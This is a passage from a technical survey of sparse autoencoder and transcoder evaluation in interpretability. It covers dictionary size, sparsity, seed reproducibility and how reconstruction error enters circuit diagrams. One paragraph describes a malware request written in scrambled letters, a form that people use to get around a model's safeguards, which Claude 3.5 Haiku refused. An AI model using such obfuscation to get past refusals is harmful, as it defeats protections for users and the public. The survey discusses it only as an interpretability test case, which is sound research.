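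A latent could also score low on sensitivity because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's original examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

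Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was slightly higher at higher L0. It also declined with width in all seven types of SAE compared at smaller dictionary sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs. This suggests that absorption is not the only reason latents miss relevant texts, or that Matryoshka training does not remove all absorption.

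These averages cover only common latents that respond to short passages. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. A latent for a rare behaviour would probably have been excluded.

High sensitivity also does not rule out absorption. In the code example, all 15 texts that activate the code latent would be in languages other than Python. A language model imitating them might never write Python, and the latent would then score 100% while missing a sixth of all code. Sensitivity measures how reliably a latent responds to texts like those that already activate it, which can be a narrower group than its label suggests.

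Averages over latents usually give every latent equal weight, so they can also hide problems in the latents that contribute most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's share of the sum of the coefficients on a token. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents contributed a median of 7.8% of that sum, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Some SAEs scored well on standard interpretability tests even though the latents with the largest contributions were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

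## Do the results depend on dictionary size, sparsity and random seed?

An SAE's dictionary depends on the width and sparsity chosen before training and on the random seed that sets its initial weights. A researcher may therefore find a latent in one SAE and no sign of it in another SAE for the same layer.

This matters more because dictionaries do not seem to be approaching a single correct one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such a dictionary canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no latent divides into simpler parts). The paper compares SAEs of different sizes and finds that small dictionaries are incomplete and that many latents in large ones are not atomic.

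### Dictionary size

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an example with base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. All four labels are reasonable, but how many base64 features the model appears to have depends on the SAE. Setting one of the narrow latents to zero removes only part of what the broad latent covered.

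A larger SAE can also have latents for features the smaller one missed. To separate these two cases, Leask and colleagues added the contribution of a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction, a method they call stitching. The latent is new if the error falls, and repeats something the smaller SAE already represents if the error rises. For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 and the added latent contributes 0.9. If the smaller SAE had missed the feature, the squared error in that direction falls from 1 to 0.01. If the smaller SAE had already recovered 0.9, the total becomes 1.8 and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.64.

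The similarity between directions predicted the outcome of these tests well enough to replace most of them. In layer 8 of GPT-2, Leask and colleagues compared an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. They counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were new, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of the new latents was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 on text where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, so lacking the latent probably caused some of the error there.

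The other 879 latents resembled latents in the smaller SAE and could replace them in groups, which usually lowered the number of active latents. Some of the 879 had split from a single broader latent, as in the base64 example. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them.

Sparsity encourages latents that combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape has six latents and uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with one for each combination has nine and uses only one. Both can reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second is sparser and has no latent for "blue". Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes would take 200 separate latents or 10,000 combined ones, so a wider dictionary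 has room for more combinations.

To look for combined latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one. The first SAE, for GPT-2, had 49,152 latents. The second (a "meta-SAE") had 2,304, and represented each of the first SAE's directions with about four of them. For example, it represented a latent for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that represented a direction, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

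The parts found by the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the first SAE's directions. The result also describes the dictionary rather than the model's computation. A direction for Einstein may overlap with a direction for scientists because the two are related in meaning, even if the model never builds "Einstein" from such parts.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task, but their own tests show that this is hard. When they measured how well a single latent could detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, the best width differed from one dataset to another.

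### Sparsity

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0, the average number of latents active per input, has a correct value, because an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong directions. Papers usually present the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no correct value.

Take two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions a and b and strength 1 when present. A occurs alone on 10% of tokens, B alone on 10%, and both together on 10%. A TopK SAE with two latents and k = 2 can reconstruct everything exactly with the directions a and b. With k = 1, it has to leave out one feature whenever both are present. It can then lower its error by tilting the second latent towards A, to 0.85b + 0.53a:

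| Features present | Squared error, correct directions | Squared error, tilted direction |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.28 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.100 | 0.038 |

The wrong dictionary has less than half the error of the correct one, but its second latent adds some of A to every token that contains B. This is a form of hedging, caused here by too few active latents rather than too few latents in the dictionary.

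Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, yet the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Features that tended not to occur together also mixed, with a negative sign. In their illustration, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

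They also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Correcting L0 later does not fully fix this. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right ones.

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At a low L0, a perfect dictionary would look worse on such a plot than a mixed one.

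Nobody knows how many features a real activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Tests that detect concepts with a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. The published SAEs compared earlier all had far fewer active latents than that.

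The figure of 200 is rough. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect happened in an SAE with an L0 of 750. And if activations contain dense components or curved features, there may be no exact number of features to match. Still, the result is a reason to doubt SAEs with a very low L0, and having to read 200 latents for every token would remove much of the convenience that makes SAEs attractive.

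### Random seed

Training the same SAE from several random seeds tests whether the results agree, much as Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

They first had to match the latents of the two SAEs, because an SAE's latents have no fixed order. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as present in both SAEs only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

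When SAEs with about 33,000 latents were trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents reappeared in a second run with a different seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

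Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short fragments of words.

This weakens any conclusion based on the absence of a latent. If a latent for some behaviour appears in only 5% of training runs, there is a 63% chance that it will appear in none of nine independent runs.

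The overlap between seeds fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Leask and colleagues that 94% of latents matched between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, since those were ReLU SAEs and mostly narrower. Paulo and Belrose also warn that every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, according to its developers, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from their shared starting point.

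In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure the reliability of individual latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was 75%. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, layers and widths differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

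They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The next table gives results for several kinds of SAE, all with 16,384 latents and trained on the same layer.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
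| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explain the same share of the variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore a poor indicator of how much a dictionary depends on its seed.

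In the TopK rows, the latents became less reproducible as L0 went up. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to raise L0, because reproducible latents can still be wrong. When L0 is too low, training systematically favors mixing correlated features, so an SAE may learn the same mixtures from every seed.

Unstable latents had much less influence on the model's predictions than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention substrings (39%, compared with 11% for stable latents), while stable latents more often represented phrases or grammatical roles. Ignoring unstable latents may therefore take little away from a general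 account of a layer. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so we can learn little from them about latents for rare behaviours.

### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Training longer makes dictionaries more reproducible, but the reconstruction error can't be used to decide when to stop. Two papers from workshops at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found that the error stops falling long before separately trained dictionaries match.

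Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Liu measured agreement as the average similarity between each latent and its closest match in an SAE with a different seed. Even random directions would average about 0.30 on this measure, because each has many possible matches. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when agreement was still no better than chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance value.

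Liu also checked language models, and in layer 21 of Pythia-410M, SAEs of different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance value after enough training. The chance value is lower in spaces with more dimensions, so these ratios do not show that the SAEs agreed better than those for the arithmetic model.

High agreement early in training can be misleading. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped activating, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below its level without restarts.

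The other workshop paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports cases where reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when the latents were active lagged behind. So two SAEs can have similar directions but encode the same text differently.

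Training on more data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare each with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

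Performance changed much less. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents and k = 80, loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. The remaining loss increase was about 60% larger at 5 million tokens than at 500 million, which is easy to miss when scores are this close to 1. At 50 million it was only about 15% larger than at 500 million, even though most latents still had no close match. Scores for automated interpretability and absorption did not improve consistently with more data.

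Most latents had a recognisable partner well before they had a close match. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. In one such pair from a ReLU SAE with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller training run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

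The matching figures may overstate how well latents match across different seeds. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries would eventually match given enough data, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. It may not be unique. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows, in a simplified model, that the training objective itself can produce merged and split latents. In that case, neither more data nor better optimisation would remove them.

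### Maps at different scales

One reply is that different dictionaries can all be accurate. Leask and colleagues describe SAEs of different sizes as offering different levels of detail. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, extends the idea to random seeds. Its dictionaries had an average similarity of only about 0.35 between runs, which it attributes to "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same space.

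A road atlas can be drawn from a street plan by leaving out detail. If a small dictionary is similarly a coarser description than a large one, a fixed rule should predict its code from the large dictionary's code, which can be tested on new text. In the base64 example, the broad latent should be active whenever any of the three narrow latents is. The stitching results partly support this, because groups of latents could replace one another. The meta-SAE results support it less, because smaller parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions.

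Dictionary size can't explain differences between SAEs that vary only in random seed, because their dictionaries are the same size. They can differ because different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. One SAE has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. But the closest match between the two dictionaries has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual similarity threshold they have no latents in common.

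In this example, both dictionaries describe the data equally well. If the activations clustered along the directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first dictionary would describe them better, with shorter codes. So a difference between seeds is harmless only if the model has no preferred directions there, or if the conclusion does not depend on those directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this kind of ambiguity. The unstable latents from different seeds occupied nearly the same part of activation space, though their individual directions differed. They also built artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features from almost every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

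In GPT-2, however, the shared part of the space was large. By their measure, the unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Agreement on a region of that size is a much weaker finding than agreement on a plane. They acknowledge that their results show the mechanism is possible, not that it accounts for every unstable latent.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn similar latents. With suitable design and training choices, their TopK SAEs for language models reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. This is compatible with the results of Paulo and Belrose, because a high average can include many poor matches. Song and colleagues also report results for SAEs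 with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. These SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues conclude that the runs had found different but valid dictionaries. However, the 0.95 score includes only the 80 best-matching latents, while the 0.77 score includes all 160, so part of the gap may come from surplus latents that match no feature well.

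In other cases, one SAE misses a concept that another captures. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each selection rule suits a particular arrangement of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU work best when a flat boundary can separate a concept from everything else. TopK works best when concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. If one SAE has a latent for such a concept and another does not, the concept cannot be recovered from the second SAE's code, so the second is not a coarser version of the first.

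The most direct way to test a particular finding is to repeat the whole analysis with other seeds, widths and values of L0. A claim that removing a concept changes an answer could hold even if the latents involved differ each time. *PhysSAE* reports that the location of causal effects was stable across different trained networks, although the dictionaries were not stable across SAEs for the same network. Because these are different comparisons, they do not quite show that different dictionaries lead to the same conclusion.

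Another option is to build a dictionary from latents that reappear across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This should help with findings about common features, but it could make findings about rare behaviours worse, because the selection removes unstable latents, which tend to be seldom active.

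## How does the error enter circuit diagrams?

A circuit diagram, also called an attribution graph, shows how latents influenced one another and the output while a model processed one prompt. For example, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In their diagram, latents for "accountant" are active before the model writes "an", and they activate other latents that promote that word.

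A circuit diagram describes the steps of a computation, so it can be wrong in more ways than a single latent's label can. Reconstruction error appears as separate nodes, and without them the diagram would not fully account for the model's output.

### Building the diagram

Most recent diagrams use transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it, whereas a transcoder can stand in for a feed-forward component, which is nonlinear and hard to trace through. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method that many later papers follow. For a given prompt, it has four steps:

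1. Replace the output y of each feed-forward component with the transcoder's prediction ŷ.
2. Add the error e = y − ŷ, measured on this prompt, as a constant. Each layer and token gets its own error node.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the factors that normalise the activations, at their values from the original run.
4. Compute the direct effect of every node on every later node.

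After the third step, the latents' selection rule is the only nonlinearity left. The direct effect of latent s on latent t is then a simple product:

effect(s → t) = a · w

Here a is the coefficient of s, and w is how much t's score changes per unit of s, summed over all the linear routes between them. Apart from constant terms, t's score is the sum of the effects of earlier latents, input tokens and error nodes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, for an earlier version of the method, that the effects add up without error nodes only if the transcoders make no errors.

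An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs of its own, because nothing in the diagram explains where the error came from.

### Why the diagram always matches the model

The second step guarantees that the diagram reproduces the model's output on its prompt, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ. Suppose a component adds 5 to a token's logit. A good transcoder might predict 4, leaving 1 for the error node, while one with random weights might predict −2, leaving 7. Both diagrams give exactly the right logit, even though the random transcoder explains nothing about how the component works.

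The match is therefore not evidence that the latents explain the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Without the error nodes, the top predictions agree on only about half of prompts, although that test excluded tokens the model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

Freezing the attention patterns creates a gap that the error nodes don't measure, so a diagram can have very small error nodes and still leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B. The diagram traces the answer to a latent active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention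 patterns.

### How much of the influence starts at error nodes?

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built an earlier kind of diagram from SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They studied how the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The SAE errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance, and each error was a node in the diagram. To test a set of nodes C, they fixed all other nodes at their average values and computed

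faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen nodes do as well as the whole model.

Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the performance, but these included error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating effects. The pattern also fits the larger increase in spliced loss from residual-stream SAEs.

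The errors could not produce the behaviour by themselves. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by setting only a few of the circuit's latents to their average values, even when they left every error node in place. The latents also did much worse without the errors. The number of nodes of each kind is a poor measure of which contributed more, because one error node is a whole vector and may contain many features.

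Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence instead. They take the absolute value of every effect in the diagram and scale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the scaled effects along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding up all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. Two scores follow:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through latents alone. The rest starts at an error node somewhere along the way.
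- The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from latent B and 20% from an error node. B gets 75% from latent A and 25% from another error node, and A gets everything from an input token. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.60. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error shares, which are 0.80 for the output, 0.75 for B and 1 for A. Their weights are 1, 0.80 and 0.60, so the score is about 0.83. Completeness is higher because it counts the steps that latents explain even when the path, traced further back, ends in an error node.

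For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these values:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each step, but the per-layer diagram loses far more over whole paths, probably because its paths are longer. In diagrams for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each cross-layer step keeps 80% of the influence and each per-layer step keeps 78%, whole paths keep 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores. An explanation with many steps therefore needs much smaller errors at each step than a short one to keep the same share of the influence.

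Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging steps that the model may take one after another. In one example, the per-layer diagram has a chain of seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer diagram collapses into latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a diagram less faithful to the model's mechanism, even though its replacement score is higher.

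Other factors also raise the scores without improving the explanation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the JumpReLU transcoder had the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst FVU. It used 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the best-scoring type, so influence had more paths around the error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, but does not explain why. A diagram built from all of a model's own neurons has no reconstruction error, so its replacement score is 1 even if the neurons are hard to interpret.

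Published diagrams also leave out more than the error nodes account for, because even a short prompt can produce millions of effects and researchers keep only the most influential nodes. For one prompt about an invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues count everything removed as error and report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept at their default setting.

Error nodes can dominate on unusual text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters. Almost all nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the diagram could not show what had activated the latents related to refusal. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use text like this, so an average score over ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how well diagrams work in such cases.

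### Interventions change the error

Since a diagram matches the model by construction, the test is whether it predicts the effect of changing a latent. Hanna and Ameisen found that setting the "accountant" latents and others like them to zero made the correct "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying these latents by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random latents did not.

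In the diagram, the error stays fixed during an intervention. In the model, the intervention changes later activations, and an SAE or transcoder makes a different error on the changed activations:

change in activation = change in reconstruction + change in error

The diagram leaves out the last term. This omission is harmless if the error is unrelated to the latent that someone changed, but the error also depends on the activation.

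Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the linearised copy behind the diagram by making the same changes in both, with the errors held constant. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over later layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause much of the mismatch in size, so holding the errors constant is probably not the only problem.

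The diagrams did better at ranking effects. Over 20 prompts, the influence they showed one latent having on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are almost guaranteed to agree when attention stays frozen, so only effects through intermediate latents are a real test. They also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their case studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

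### Latents that enter or leave the code

An intervention can also change which latents are active. A standard attribution graph includes only the latents that were active in the original run, on the assumption that the same ones stay active. Li tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, each pair covering two successive layers of the residual stream.

Setting one latent in the earlier layer to zero changed the set of active latents in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent by only 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. This happens because many inactive latents have scores just below the TopK cut-off, so a small change can push one of them over it. Its coefficient then jumps from zero to about the value of the cut-off, and another latent drops to zero. When the set changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84%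 of the squared change in the code.

Li corrected for this with a "margin graph", which predicts the change in every latent's score, including the inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. To compare the two graphs, Li divided the length of the error in the predicted change by the length of the true change. A value of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives 1. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph.

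The problem depends on the selection rule. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU in their transcoders, which also makes coefficients jump at a threshold, but Li didn't measure any pairs that used it.

Li tested whether better coefficients give better predictions of the model's behaviour, using 200 prompts that test subject–verb agreement and scaling down one latent at a time in layer 3. For each intervention, Li inserted the predicted layer-4 coefficients into the model together with the original reconstruction error, ran the rest of the model, and compared the change in its preference for the correct verb with the change the intervention actually caused. The table gives the average error over the 4,893 interventions whose effect was large enough to measure.

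| Layer-4 coefficients, with the original error | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Unchanged coefficients | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did about twice as badly as the standard graph. Even the exact coefficients did worse than assuming nothing had changed, so inaccurate coefficients can't be the explanation. Li reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly by combining the exact coefficients with the new error, so the cause must be the reconstruction error.

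A small example shows how this happens. Take an SAE with two perpendicular latents, P and Q, and only one active latent per token. An intervention moves the activation slightly, and Q overtakes P:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.00, 0.98) | (1.00, 1.03) |
| Reconstruction | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.03) |
| Error | (0, 0.98) | (1.00, 0) |

The activation has moved by only 0.05, but the reconstruction has moved by 1.44. The error has moved almost as far in nearly the opposite direction, cancelling most of the reconstruction's movement. The standard graph wrongly predicts that P stays active, but adding the old error to its prediction gives (1.00, 0.98), only 0.05 from the true activation. Adding the old error to the correct new code gives (0, 2.01), 1.40 away. This sum counts Q twice, because the old error already contained Q, and leaves out P.

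Real SAEs show a milder form of this. On the public TopK pairs, the latents that entered or left the code produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's own change in activation, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. So "removing latent A activates latent B" can correctly predict the SAE's output even if the model's own activation has barely moved towards B. Researchers should apply the selection rule again if they want to predict the next layer's code. The standard graph was better in this test for predicting the model's output with the reconstruction error held fixed, though its prediction error was still only about 38% lower than that from assuming no change.

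The loss is greater over several steps. Li predicted codes two layers ahead by converting the change at the middle layer into latents and back, which drops the change in that layer's error. The prediction error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, so the predictions were almost useless. Passing the change in activation through both layers without converting it to latents in the middle gave a prediction error of 0.053.

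These results come from very small models, and the test of the model's output covers one task and one pair of SAEs. Diagrams based on transcoders should also lose less at each step, because they replace only the feed-forward outputs and leave the rest of the residual stream intact. Still, predicting the latents accurately is clearly not enough to predict the model accurately.

The TopK cut-off also makes diagrams from different seeds look less alike than they are. Li rewrote the latents of one SAE pair as combinations of latents from another seed, which recovered 85% of the first pair's graph (by squared size). The recovered share fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its active latents, and most of the loss came from latents just below the cut-off.

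### Accurate reconstruction and faithful replacement

Training transcoders to reconstruct more accurately shrinks the error nodes, but it does not always make the replacement behave more like the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much cruder replacement, the model's own feed-forward components with all but the most active neurons (around 50 per token) set to zero.

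In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons alone reconstructed poorly, with an FVU above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the neurons' output. With this correction, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders, although the FVU was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding more trained terms to the correction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's output.

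Some of the neurons' advantage in this comparison may come from a difference in training targets. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction. Karvonen showed how much a trained correction to an SAE's output can help without any change in the code.

The methods rank differently again by replacement score. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The score measures how influence divides between latents and error nodes within a diagram, so a diagram can score well even if the model behaves quite differently once the error nodes are removed.

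Many transcoder latents were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% of active latents in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how transcoders and the original components respond to small changes in their input, which a diagram must capture to predict the effect of an intervention. Only the latents that matched neurons responded like the original component. The other latents also varied more between training seeds, so predictions about interventions on them deserve less trust.

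These other latents can still help show what a model represents. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neurons. The transcoder is therefore better for finding specific phrases, even where pruned neurons reproduce the model's predictions more closely.

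## Which theorems bound the error, and what do they bound?

The findings so far are measurements on particular models, layers and texts. A theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold, so it could provide a rule that turns a known error into a limit on how wrong a conclusion can be, which is one of the five things a theory of the instrument needs. Researchers have proved several theorems about SAEs, but these bound different quantities, and real SAEs violate many of their assumptions.

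### A bound from compressed sensing

Two codes, z and z′, can differ greatly even if each has at most k active latents and both accurately reconstruct the same activation x from the same dictionary D. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the codes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both produce the zero vector exactly.

The restricted isometry property rules out such cases. A dictionary has this property at level δ if every code z with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies

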